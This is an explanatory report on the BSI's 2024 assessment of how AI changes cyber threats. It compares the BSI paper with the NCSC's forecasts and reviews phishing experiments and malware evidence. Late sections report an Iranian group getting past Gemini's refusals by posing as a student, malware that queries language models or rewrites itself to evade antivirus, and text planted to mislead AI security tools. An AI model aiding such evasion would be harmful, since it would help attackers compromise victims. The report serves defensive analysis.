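# The German BSI's 2024 assessment of AI and the cyber threat landscape

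## What the BSI published in April 2024

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI) is Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. It warns of security flaws, writes technical standards and advises public bodies, companies and private citizens. It has existed since 1 January 1991. According to Niggemann (2024), in *Aktuelles zur Cyber-Sicherheitslage*, it had a 2024 budget of €237.9 million and about 1,785 posts. The BSI's overview page *Artificial Intelligence* describes a centre of expertise for AI, set up in 2019, and research on protecting AI systems, using AI to protect other systems, and the new attacks AI makes possible.

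In April 2024 the BSI published *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?* (2024), a short research paper on AI and cyberattacks. Its German title is *Einfluss von KI auf die Cyberbedrohungslandschaft*. Version 1.0 is dated 23 April, and the BSI announced it in a press release on 30 April. The English text of the release appears in Silicon Saxony's *BSI: How AI is changing the cyber threat landscape* (2024). The German technology news site heise online initially had exclusive access to the paper and quoted it at some length in *BSI: AI enables "unprecedented quality" for phishing attacks*.

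The BSI's paper surveyed AI tools that attackers could already obtain and assessed how the threat might develop in the near future. It focused mainly on large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and can write prose and program code. ChatGPT had brought such models to the general public about a year and a half earlier.

### How an attack runs, and where a language model can help

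Most break-ins go through the same few stages. Claims about "AI-powered attacks" usually concern one of them, so it matters which.

An attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out who works at the target, which of its systems face the internet, and which of those run outdated software. The attacker then tries to gain first access through either social engineering or a software vulnerability. Social engineering means manipulating people into actions or disclosures that help the attacker, and its most common form is phishing, which uses deceptive messages. A vulnerability is a security flaw, and the code or method that takes advantage of it is called an exploit.

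The BSI's annual report for 2024, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland*, describes how the software an attacker installs depends on how they got in. An attacker who gets in through an employee's computer normally installs malware (software written to do harm) that connects to a server the attacker controls. An attacker who gets in through a firewall or a remote-access gateway typically leaves a small program that waits for a connection from outside. Defenders who watch for connections to known hostile addresses will miss this second kind of program.

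The attacker spreads from the first machine to others, collecting access rights, until the valuable data or the central controls are within reach. The last stage is theft or damage. In a ransomware attack, the intruder locks the victim's data and demands money to unlock it. Since 2021, according to the same BSI report, attackers have also regularly threatened to publish data they copied before locking it. One reason for this added threat is that victims with working backups can refuse to pay for the key. The share of victims who paid fell from 56 percent at the start of 2021 to 36 percent by the time of the report.

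On 19 April 2024, four days before the date on the paper, BSI president Claudia Plattner told the first conference of Germany's federal and state digital ministers how an LLM can be used in a ransomware attack. Plattner (2024), *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung*, lists several uses. AI coding assistants speed up the writing of malicious code and reduce the knowledge needed to write it. AI speeds up the analysis and exploitation of vulnerabilities, lets an attacker send well-written, individually tailored messages in bulk, and sorts through stolen data faster. It can also "support" the victim in paying the ransom in cryptocurrency (the ironic quotation marks are Plattner's).

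Matthias Heck and Raphael Zimmer, who head two of the BSI's AI units, explained in the agency's magazine *Mit Sicherheit* (2024) that attackers can use AI to find sensitive items in large amounts of stolen data more quickly, and so strengthen their extortion threats.

Plattner described the effects in terms of speed and scale, with scale including attacks across language barriers. Nothing on the list deals specifically with spreading through a network, when an intruder has to react to what they find. This fits older research. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) summarizes a survey of attackers' use of AI, with an outlook from 2021, which concluded that AI mainly affected the opening steps (reconnaissance, preparation and first access) and that attacks still needed human supervision.

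### The general thesis and three forecasts

The BSI argued that generative AI, especially LLMs, lowers the entry barrier for cyberattacks and increases the "scope, speed and impact" of malicious activity. The lower barrier enables people who could not have mounted an attack before, while greater speed and scope mostly benefit those who already could. For this second group, the BSI described general productivity gains. Defenders may therefore face more attackers, more active attackers, or both.

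The agency said it was seeing actual misuse mainly in social engineering and the generation of malicious code. The evidence is probably weaker for malicious code. In its annual report that November, the BSI conceded that the use of language models to produce malware is hard to prove, since working code need not show who or what wrote it.

On the particular threats, the paper and the press release come down to three statements:

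- AI lets attackers with hardly any knowledge of a language write high-quality phishing messages in it, so checking for spelling mistakes and odd phrasing is no longer enough to detect them.
- LLMs can write simple malware, but the BSI had found no AI able to write advanced, previously unknown malware on its own.
- AI can automate parts of an attack, but AI agents that break into any IT infrastructure independently did not exist and were "unlikely" to exist in the near future, as heise online quotes the paper ("highly unlikely" in the English text of the press release).

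### The assumption underneath

Only the statement about agents is explicitly about the future. The other two describe the spring of 2024, but they can also serve as forecasts if AI stays roughly where it was then. Plattner said in the press release that the BSI's assessment rested on an assumption: in the near future there would be "no significant breakthroughs" in AI, and above all none in LLMs.

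This makes the assessment a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if there is no breakthrough. That is a weaker claim than an unconditional forecast, because it is wrong only if no breakthrough comes and the prediction still turns out false. If a breakthrough does come, the forecast no longer applies and is neither right nor wrong.

For someone who has to plan a budget, that is a real limitation, because the planner wants to know how likely the bad outcome is, full stop. By the ordinary rules of probability:

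P(agents) = P(agents | no breakthrough) × P(no breakthrough) + P(agents | breakthrough) × P(breakthrough)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that independent attack agents have a 5 percent chance of appearing without a breakthrough and a 60 percent chance with one, and that a breakthrough has a 30 percent chance of happening. The overall probability is then 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 21.5 percent. "Unlikely" fairly describes the 5 percent chance but is a poor guide to the overall risk, which is more than four times as large. The difference comes from the possibility of a breakthrough, which the assumption sets aside. Plattner's statement gave no probability for that case.

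It also left two terms undefined. One is "significant breakthrough", which could mean a new kind of model, a score on some test, or a task that AI could not do before. The gap matters because AI could improve a great deal through many modest steps, none of which anyone would call a breakthrough. One reader could then argue that the condition was met and the forecast should be judged right or wrong, while another could argue that the condition no longer held and the forecast did not apply.

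The BSI also did not specify how long the "near future" is. The term surely covers one year and surely does not extend to ten, but it is unclear whether it includes an event two years away. The agency had an example of a defined period available, since Heck and Zimmer's article cites the British assessment of January 2024 and its two-year horizon.

Plattner's "we assume" could introduce a premise adopted for the sake of argument, but it could equally state what she expects. If it states an expectation, the absence of a breakthrough is a forecast that the record can confirm or refute. The BSI was more cautious in its abstract for the paper, where it wrote that the limits of the new models had yet to be explored and that it was unclear how disruptive the AI trend would be. That uncertainty is a reason to treat "no breakthrough" as a working premise and revisit it often. Plattner did promise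 to follow research closely.

### Passwords, captchas and infected models

Some of the paper's more concrete findings got less attention than the three forecasts. They come from heise online's account.

The BSI reported that AI was already making it easier to get around familiar security mechanisms, including passwords. In a brute-force attack, a program tries one password after another until one works, often using a dictionary. The BSI described models trained instead on real data from leaked databases, which raises the chance of a correct guess. People build passwords from names, years and common character substitutions, so a model trained on leaked passwords can try the likelier guesses first. The method does little against accounts that also require a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, because the right password alone doesn't open them.

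The BSI saw massive problems with captchas, the small puzzles websites use to keep automated programs out, because machines had become much better at recognizing what the puzzles show. A website that relies on a captcha to stop mass registrations or login attempts loses that protection once a program can solve it easily. The agency's annual report again listed passwords and captchas among the obstacles that language models can help attackers overcome.

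Organizations that adopt AI themselves face a different danger. A neural network consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and large models have billions of them. The BSI cited cases in which someone had hidden malware in these numbers while leaving the model almost as usable as before. Small changes to many parameters barely affect the output, so testing whether a downloaded model works does not show whether it contains malware. This malware does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, which limits the danger somewhat. But the BSI also warned of malicious code in trained models that circulate widely on certain platforms, and it considered the problem serious because so many organizations were going ahead with AI.

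The BSI was less worried about AI in reconnaissance. Attackers were already using it to map a target's systems and possible weak points, but well-protected systems usually detected this. The findings on using AI to search program code for vulnerabilities were mixed. Such analysis usually needs the source code, the human-readable form of a program. Some projects used an LLM with reverse-engineering tools, which reconstruct a program's workings from its finished form, but the results varied greatly with the complexity of the code and how well its makers had disguised it. The BSI drew no general conclusion on whether open-source software, whose code anyone can read, is more or less vulnerable than closed software.

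### Advice to defenders, and a promised update

Plattner advised that if attackers get faster and reach more targets, defenders have to increase their own speed and scale. The press release lists three ways to do this: patching faster, hardening IT systems and detecting imminent attacks earlier.

A patch is a software maker's fix for a vulnerability. Attackers can use a published patch to learn where the flaw was, and everyone who has not yet installed it stays exposed. If AI shortens the time an attacker needs to turn that knowledge into an exploit, a patching routine that used to be quick enough becomes too slow. Hardening means removing what an attacker could use, such as unneeded services or overly broad access rights. Earlier detection is for attacks that the other measures miss. The BSI warns in its annual report that after some flaws in firewalls and similar devices, the owner must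 both install the patch and check whether an intruder is already inside.

More specifically, Plattner recommended that open-source projects run AI tools on their code before malicious actors do. Attackers and maintainers can find the same flaws with these tools, so whoever looks first has the advantage. For maintainers, that advantage is only a head start, because they still have to write and distribute the fix.

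None of this advice depends on the assumption about breakthroughs. Faster patching helps even if AI does not improve, and helps more if it does.

Plattner also called on business, science and politics to pool their expertise "across national and international borders", given the shortage of skilled workers. heise online, whose translation has "national and state borders", suspected this referred to a long-running German dispute over whether the BSI should become the central office for IT security for both the federal government and the states. The suspicion looks well founded, because in the talk to the digital ministers Plattner had described what the BSI could do for the states in that role and noted that the legal framework was missing.

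The BSI acknowledged that AI also helps defenders write code, check source code for vulnerabilities, detect malware and keep track of the threat situation. It announced an update to the paper covering these uses in detail, but that update does not seem to have appeared. The paper's page gives the version as 1.0, and the BSI's overview of its AI publications, which includes a white paper from 2025, lists the original paper but no follow-up on defence.

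A companion study, which the press release mentioned alongside the update, covers the opportunities and risks of generative AI for companies and public authorities. The BSI first released it in May 2023. The English edition by Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024) lists a restructured version dated 4 April 2024, and the BSI published a further version, *Generative AI Models* (2025), in January 2025.

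In 2026, the BSI included some advice on using AI in defence in a security warning about AI. A factsheet by Bank-Verlag (2026), a service company for German banks, links to the warning and recommends AI techniques for cyber defence and for finding vulnerabilities. Silicon Saxony's *Dresden Institute for Data Protection: The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Cybersecurity* (2026) covers the warning in more detail. It mentions using AI to check an organization's own systems for flaws, keep the inventory of those systems current and make up for missing staff, but only as a supplement to existing measures.

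## How the British assessment compares

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on 24 January 2024, three months before the BSI's paper. The British assessment forecasts how AI will change the effectiveness of cyber operations over the following two years. It does not cover attacks on AI systems themselves or the risks of building AI into other systems.

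The NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, whereas the BSI mainly surveyed tools that attackers could already obtain. Secret sources may make the British forecast better informed, but they make it harder for outsiders to check. For example, the NCSC judged that some states may hold enough malware to train an AI model on, but gave no evidence that readers could look up. Readers can only compare such judgements with later events, which is much easier if the agency has said how likely something is and by when.

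Like the BSI, the NCSC assumed that there would be no breakthrough, but it defined a breakthrough more narrowly. It ruled out a "significant breakthrough in transformative AI", which its glossary describes as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. The glossary's example is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that learns to surpass people at most intellectual tasks. Plattner's assumption covered significant breakthroughs in AI generally, and in language models especially. A language model that suddenly became far better at hacking might violate the BSI's assumption but not the NCSC's, so the British forecast can be tested under more kinds of progress.

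The NCSC also said that a breakthrough could affect the development of malware and of exploits for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities with no fix yet. This is good practice under the common standards for British intelligence analysts, in which the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) asks analysts to understand the consequences if an assumption proves wrong.

### The probability yardstick

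British intelligence analysts share a scale, the probability yardstick, that ties certain phrases to ranges of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these approximate ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
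| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Analysts express probability in words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look more precise than it is. Using a fixed scale also helps them avoid vague claims. The guidance advises against sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because "might" is compatible with almost any probability.

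Some of the phrases are easy to misread. "Realistic possibility" means just under an even chance, though it could be taken to mean something much less likely. "Unlikely" still leaves a chance of between one in four and about one in three, which is a lot for a serious attack. The BSI had no such scale. One English version of its statement about attack agents uses "unlikely" and the other "highly unlikely", which would be quite different forecasts on the British scale.

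Confidence is separate from probability and describes how solid the basis for a judgement is. Two analysts can both put an event at 30 percent, one using years of good data and the other a few ambiguous reports, but the second estimate is more likely to change with new reports. British analysts can rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The NCSC's published assessment of January 2024 includes no such ratings, so readers can't tell which of its judgements had a weak basis.

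### Who gains from AI, and at what

The most useful part of the British assessment is a table that rates "uplift", the NCSC's word for how much AI improves an attacker's ability at a task. The table covers the two years from January 2024.

| Task | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organized crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
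|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing and other social engineering, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant (from low base) |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate (from low base) |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The scale runs from minimal through moderate to plain "uplift" and then "significant", so "uplift" on its own is a stronger rating than "moderate".

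Novices have the highest rating in the table for social engineering, but the rating measures improvement "from low base". Someone who used to send clumsy messages in broken German can now send good ones, so AI removes what was probably their worst weakness. An intelligence service already employs fluent writers and people who research the target, so AI mostly saves it time. After both have improved, the intelligence service is presumably still better at phishing. The NCSC expected the novices' gains to lead to more successful break-ins to devices and accounts.

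For malware and exploits, the NCSC gave highly capable states a probability instead of a size, putting their chance of "uplift" at slightly below even. It did so because it thought AI could generate malware that evades current security filters only after training on high-quality exploit data, and it saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states have enough of that data. Organized criminals already have working malware but probably lack that data, which would explain their "minimal" rating. Novices start with almost nothing, so even simple working code is a moderate gain.

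That last rating seems to conflict with the NCSC's prediction, in the text, that any limited uplift in malware, exploits and vulnerability research will "highly likely be restricted to existing threat actors that are already capable". The two are consistent if the text covers only advanced work and the table also counts basic tools, but the NCSC doesn't say so, and scoring the malware forecast therefore requires choosing an interpretation.

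The NCSC gave its lowest ratings to lateral movement, the spread from the first machine through the rest of a network. Plattner's list of AI uses in a ransomware attack had nothing specific for that stage either. Exfiltration, the copying of data out of the network, got the same "uplift" rating for every type of attacker, since a model that summarizes documents quickly helps any thief find the valuable ones. The NCSC added that stolen data would become training material and make later operations faster and more precise.

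### Where the two papers differ

The agencies broadly agreed. The NCSC expected the threat up to 2025 to come from the "evolution and enhancement" of existing techniques, and the BSI described attackers becoming more productive at what they already did. Both warned that people would no longer be able to spot phishing messages by their clumsy language.

The NCSC was more precise about timing than the BSI, which left "near future" undefined, but less precise than it first appears. Its two-year assessment period runs from January 2024 to January 2026. However, some judgements run "to 2025", one covers the next eighteen months, and another is that advanced uses of AI are unlikely "before 2025", which, read literally, covers only about eleven months.

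The NCSC's forecast is easier to use because it divides attackers into three classes. The BSI distinguished only beginners from established attackers. The NCSC also linked these two groups, judging it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, so a novice can benefit from either a public chatbot or somebody else's expertise. A small business and a defence ministry face different attackers, so they can look at different columns of the table.

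Ransomware is prominent in the British assessment. The NCSC reasoned that ransomware gangs need a way into systems, that phishing often provides one, and that AI improves phishing. It concluded that criminals' use of AI would "likely" contribute to the global ransomware threat, but did not estimate by how much. The BSI's three main statements don't single out ransomware, although Plattner had used it as the example in the talk to the digital ministers.

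The BSI went into more technical detail than the NCSC. The NCSC has no comparable findings on captchas or reverse engineering, and malware hidden in a model's parameters was outside its scope. According to heise online, the BSI also examined whether AI can automatically adapt existing malware, and found that this was so far mainly a subject of research papers.

The BSI also gave its readers more practical advice. The British assessment is for policymakers and contains hardly any, though in its press release that day the NCSC urged organizations and individuals to take protective measures. The assessment does give a reason for the BSI's advice to patch faster. The time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on those who haven't installed it was already shrinking, and the NCSC thought AI was highly likely to make this worse by speeding up the search for vulnerable devices.

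### Was the BSI less alarmist?

heise online thought so. It called the BSI's paper "strikingly less alarmist" than the British one. By its account, the NCSC had warned of massive problems in the short term, particularly with ransomware, and of a massive overall increase from 2025, while the BSI had avoided such "doomsday scenarios".

The NCSC called it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. But it described the effect as uneven, expected AI to help little with lateral movement, and considered the more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. For 2025 and after, it predicted that better tools would reach more criminals and states, which is worrying but far from catastrophic. In the announcement that Silicon Saxony reposted, the BSI made nearly the same claim as the NCSC's about volume and impact, saying that AI increases the "scope, speed and impact" of attacks,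 but did not qualify it with a probability.

heise has a better case on particular points. The NCSC predicted that AI would make it difficult for everyone, whatever their knowledge of security, to judge whether an email or a password reset request is genuine. The BSI claimed only that the conventional checks were no longer enough. The BSI also stated plainly what AI could not yet do, such as write advanced new malware on its own, and a reader looking for reassurance will find more of it there.

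The NCSC's press release probably shaped much of heise's view of the British assessment. Its headline, "Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI", emphasised one "likely" judgement from the assessment, and the cautious judgements came later. Heise was right about the tone of the announcement but mostly wrong about the assessment's forecast.

### The 2025 and 2026 revisions

The NCSC replaced its two-year forecast before the two years were up, publishing *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. The minister Pat McFadden presented it at the agency's annual conference and, as Tech Monitor reported, described it as a declassified intelligence assessment.

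The NCSC dropped the assumption of no breakthrough and wrote instead that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means 55 to 75 percent. The main assumption it kept is about defenders. If their protections lag or stay the same, there is a realistic possibility that critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. This assumption is more useful for planning a budget because defenders can influence whether it holds.

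The NCSC also revised its 2024 view that AI would give limited help with finding flaws and writing exploits. It now judged that the most significant development would highly likely come in this area. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The NCSC also thought AI was highly likely to make skilled attackers who can adapt or build their own models better at finding and using zero-days. It expected that a "digital divide" would almost certainly emerge between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that don't.

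The 2025 British assessment includes a judgement on full automation, which the 2024 British assessment lacked. It states that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" are unlikely to 2027 and that skilled people will "need to remain in the loop". The second statement is too firm given the first, because "unlikely" leaves a 25 to 35 percent chance of attacks that don't need skilled people in the loop. The BSI's forecast also concerns a different event, the development of agents that can independently compromise *any* infrastructure. That is harder to achieve than an advanced automated attack that succeeds against some target.

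Attacks on AI systems, excluded in 2024, also came into scope. The NCSC listed prompt injection among the methods that already worked. In prompt injection, an attacker feeds instructions to an AI system, directly or through material it reads, to make it misbehave. The NCSC still expected better versions of existing techniques, saw the most capable states as best placed, and described novices' gains as starting from a low base.

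In November 2026 the NCSC extended its forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and its annual review. It judged it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure by 2028, a forecast that made headlines. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a second forecast, also rated highly likely, that China, Russia and other states will "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" by the same date. The NCSC named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure.

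These forecasts are much more specific than anything from 2024. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that the NCSC's chief executive made a milder forecast a few months earlier, saying attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale. The two forecasts concern different events, so the move from "likely" to "highly likely" doesn't show that the NCSC grew more worried.

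The underlying account of the threat changed less. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the NCSC judged that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to increase their "speed, scale and efficiency". This is close to the BSI's formulation of two and a half years earlier. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and social engineering, and that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways. The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, also notes a warning that attackers could exploit flaws found with AI before organizations install the patches.

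Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered vulnerabilities. But the situation was changing quickly, and on 1 December, four weeks after the review, the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

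In 2024 the NCSC wrote that more work was needed to understand how far the use of AI in defence would limit the threat. By 2026 it believed that, provided they invest, the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can change them. By then it had some experience from a government pilot. Martin says the pilot was planned for four weeks, grew into a larger programme and found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical.

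### What a date and a probability make checkable

A forecast with a date and a probability can be scored, but rarely from one event, because "unlikely" events sometimes happen even when the forecast is sound. A fair test uses many judgements together. About three of every ten events that the NCSC calls unlikely should happen, and about seventeen of every twenty that it calls highly likely. If all ten unlikely events happened, something would be wrong with the analysts' judgement. Nobody can run this test on the BSI's paper, because it makes only one explicit forecast and gives no probability or date for it.

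Headlines tend to omit the probability. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the press release on the 2026 review, described the country as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) uses "will" in its headline but "likely" in its summary. The actual judgement was 80 to 90 percent on the yardstick. If no such attack comes, people who read only the headlines will conclude that the NCSC was wrong, even though it had left a 10 to 20 percent chance of no attack.

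Some of the wording is still ambiguous. "By 2028" could mean the start or end of that year, although the press release's "within two years" suggests the end. "AI-powered malware" could mean malware written with a chatbot's help or malware that queries a model while it runs. The first kind may well have been used in ransomware attacks already without anyone being able to prove it, a difficulty the BSI acknowledged in 2024.

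## Phishing and malicious code: forecast and outcome

Bad German used to be a useful warning sign of phishing. Most of the world's criminals don't speak German, and it is hard to write convincingly because it has three genders, four cases and a choice between the formal *Sie* and the familiar *du*. Far more attackers can write passable English, so clumsy language probably protected German companies better than American ones. The BSI thought AI was removing this protection when it warned of phishing of "unprecedented quality".

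Attackers use AI to overcome language barriers. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes North Korean cryptocurrency thieves who used Google's Gemini model to write work-related messages in Spanish. Three months later, Google's team warned of "hyper-personalized, culturally nuanced lures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used*.

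Attackers can write better phishing messages without sending more of them, and sending more does not necessarily lead to more break-ins. Message quality, message volume and the frequency of break-ins therefore each need separate evidence.

### Are the messages better?

The best-known experiment dates from 2024. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear-phishing, which is phishing aimed at a chosen person, on 101 volunteers from universities and the areas around them. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know that anyone would record their clicks. Chance decided which of four kinds of email each person got:

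- Ordinary phishing, adapted from spam: 12 percent clicked the link.
- An email by human experts: 54 percent.
- Emails that an AI tool researched and wrote alone: 54 percent.
- Emails from the same tool with human corrections: 56 percent.

The tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email tailored to it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases.

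The tie between AI and the experts is weak evidence that they perform equally well, because each group had only about 25 people. One click moves the rate by four points, and the margin of error is roughly twenty points either way. The tasks also differed. The experts wrote one email, an offer of research collaboration, to suit everyone in their group, while the tool could draw on each person's own projects and colleagues. However, the gap between the AI emails and ordinary phishing is too large to be due to chance. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), has the same click rates, so despite its date it is not evidence about newer models.

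Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in Germany for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of its regular phishing training.

| Type of email | Recipients | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized, written by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Personalized, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
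| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |

AI brought no advantage for generic emails. That makes sense if the human version is already in good German, as a university's own training template presumably is. Two years earlier, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written phishing in a large organization and found broadly similar rates of opening, clicking and entering data.

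The main effect of AI in Braunschweig was to make personalization cheaper. The researcher, a phishing specialist, had five minutes to read about each person and two to write, and needed almost twelve hours for 100 emails. The AI system took about 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor, at a cost of about three US cents. Writing by hand is still better for an attacker who wants one particular executive, but one who wants any foothold in a large organization can now send thousands of tailored emails that cost about US$30 per thousand to generate.

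Czybik and colleagues write that AI personalization "almost triples" the click rate, which probably overstates the effect. Everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, whereas 3,731 of the 4,331 people who got a generic one had none. Among the other 600, click rates ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 percent depending on the subgroup. Part of the gap in click rates therefore seems to come from differences between the recipients rather than from the AI's writing.

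Unexpectedly, the employees with the most public information clicked significantly less often than the others. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models, given plenty of material, paraphrased it so much that concrete details were lost. Another possible explanation is that people with long public profiles get many unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them.

The two experiments gave different results on whether AI matches a skilled human, and their set-ups explain much of the difference. Heiding and colleagues compared one of the best models of 2024 with a single group email. The Braunschweig team compared small open models, which an attacker can run privately, with emails that a specialist had tailored one by one. Neither experiment included the strongest models of 2026. The Braunschweig rates are probably also low because the staff knew a phishing exercise was coming and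 had training material to hand. The university let the emails past its spam filter, which could have raised the rates, but this mattered little because the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the team tested it.

People's impressions of AI-written phishing emails fit the click rates. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants saw three AI-written spear-phishing emails and another saw three real ones from an industry database. Participants rated the AI-written emails high for quality and low for suspiciousness. These ratings measure only what people think of an email when asked, not how they act on it when they are busy.

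None of these studies tests the BSI's exact claim. A direct test would compare two groups of attackers who don't speak German, one with AI and one without. The group with AI would probably do better.

### More messages, and more victims?

There is less evidence on the volume of phishing. The American telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches. The 2025 edition found that the use of AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled in two years, according to a summary by the security company DomainTools. But the same attackers may have started using AI to write their emails without sending more of them.

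Raw counts don't show whether AI has increased phishing either. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures in which reported phishing rose from about 115,000 cases in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT was available for only a little more than the last year of that period. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cites 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, but one quarter can't show a trend.

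The main reason to expect more phishing messages is profit. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. Google's team found that sellers on criminal forums in 2025 advertised almost every notable AI tool as a help with phishing. The tools were often sold by subscription, with a free version that contained advertisements.

It is even harder to say whether more attacks succeed, and two good sources seem to contradict each other. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) ranks software flaws as the most common way into a victim's systems, at 31 percent of breaches. Stolen passwords and other credentials had ranked first in every earlier edition. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the period covered as November 2024 to October 2025. However, Help Net Security's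 *phishing reclaims the top initial access spot attackers experiment with ai tools* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 phishing was again the most common way in among cases from Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco. Phishing accounted for over a third of the cases in which Talos could determine how the attacker got in.

The Verizon and Talos figures can both be right, because Verizon pools data from many contributors over a year, while Talos covers its own clients over three months. Shares are also a poor measure of phishing's success, because its share can fall even as the number of victims rises, if other attacks rise faster. Some of the stolen credentials in Verizon's data surely came from earlier phishing.

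Looking only at email may also miss changes in social engineering, because attackers are moving to phones, partly because people have become warier of email. Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds* reports that fraudulent texts and calls succeed 40 percent more often than phishing emails. Verizon's summary gives the same figure as "up 40%", which sounds like growth over time.

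None of these breach figures separates AI-written messages from the rest. The experiments show that AI can raise click rates cheaply, but not every click leads to a break-in, and nobody has measured how many additional break-ins have resulted.

### From simple malware to malware that asks for help

The BSI's findings on malicious code range from simple malware, which LLMs could already write, to advanced new malware that AI writes on its own. The automatic alteration of existing malware falls between the two, and the press release on Silicon Saxony mentions "first proofs of concept" for it.

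Security software recognizes much known malware by characteristic patterns in its code, so a version that does the same thing with different code may go undetected. Attackers have long had conventional programs for producing such versions, but a language model could in principle produce far more varied ones.

The BSI's assessment was right about the most basic use of AI for malicious code, and attackers soon went beyond it. By late 2025, Google had found criminal forums advertising AI tools that write malware for a given purpose or improve existing malware. States used ordinary chatbots. An Iranian group that had relied on public hacking tools began developing its own with Gemini's help, and got around refusals by posing as a student with a university project. The group also pasted into Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google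 disrupt the campaign.

Attackers then built malware that queries a language model while running, which none of the BSI's three statements covers. The file need not contain the harmful commands, so an analyst who examines it finds only a request for them. Google's team first saw this in a live operation in June 2025, when a hacking group backed by the Russian government used a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program queried an openly available model for commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents, ran whatever the model returned, and sent the results to the attackers.

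The commands were elementary, and the group could easily have written them into the program itself. At most, the model helps conceal the malware, but it also makes the malware dependent on an outside service that can block it. Google listed five malware families with unusual AI features in November 2025. Three had appeared in real operations, and two, including a ransomware program, were experimental. Of the three, one contained text meant to mislead AI-based security software, and another used AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for passwords and similar secrets.

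Malware that uses AI to alter its own code was also experimental in 2025. A program called PROMPTFLUX had a function that asked Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would miss it, and one version was meant to do this every hour. But the developer had disabled the self-modification in the samples Google examined, and the program couldn't yet break into anything.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at developing malware, and SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) described several malware families that request new source code from Gemini as they run. In May, the next edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian attackers had used against Ukrainian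 organizations. Both contained large amounts of harmless AI-written code as camouflage.

The camouflage was crude. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, only to make the program look active. CANFAIL contains comments written by the model explaining that certain blocks of code are not in use. In April 2024, heise online reported the BSI's view that AI using complicated methods of disguise was not yet a reality. Adding filler code is a simple method, but attackers were now using AI to disguise malware in the field.

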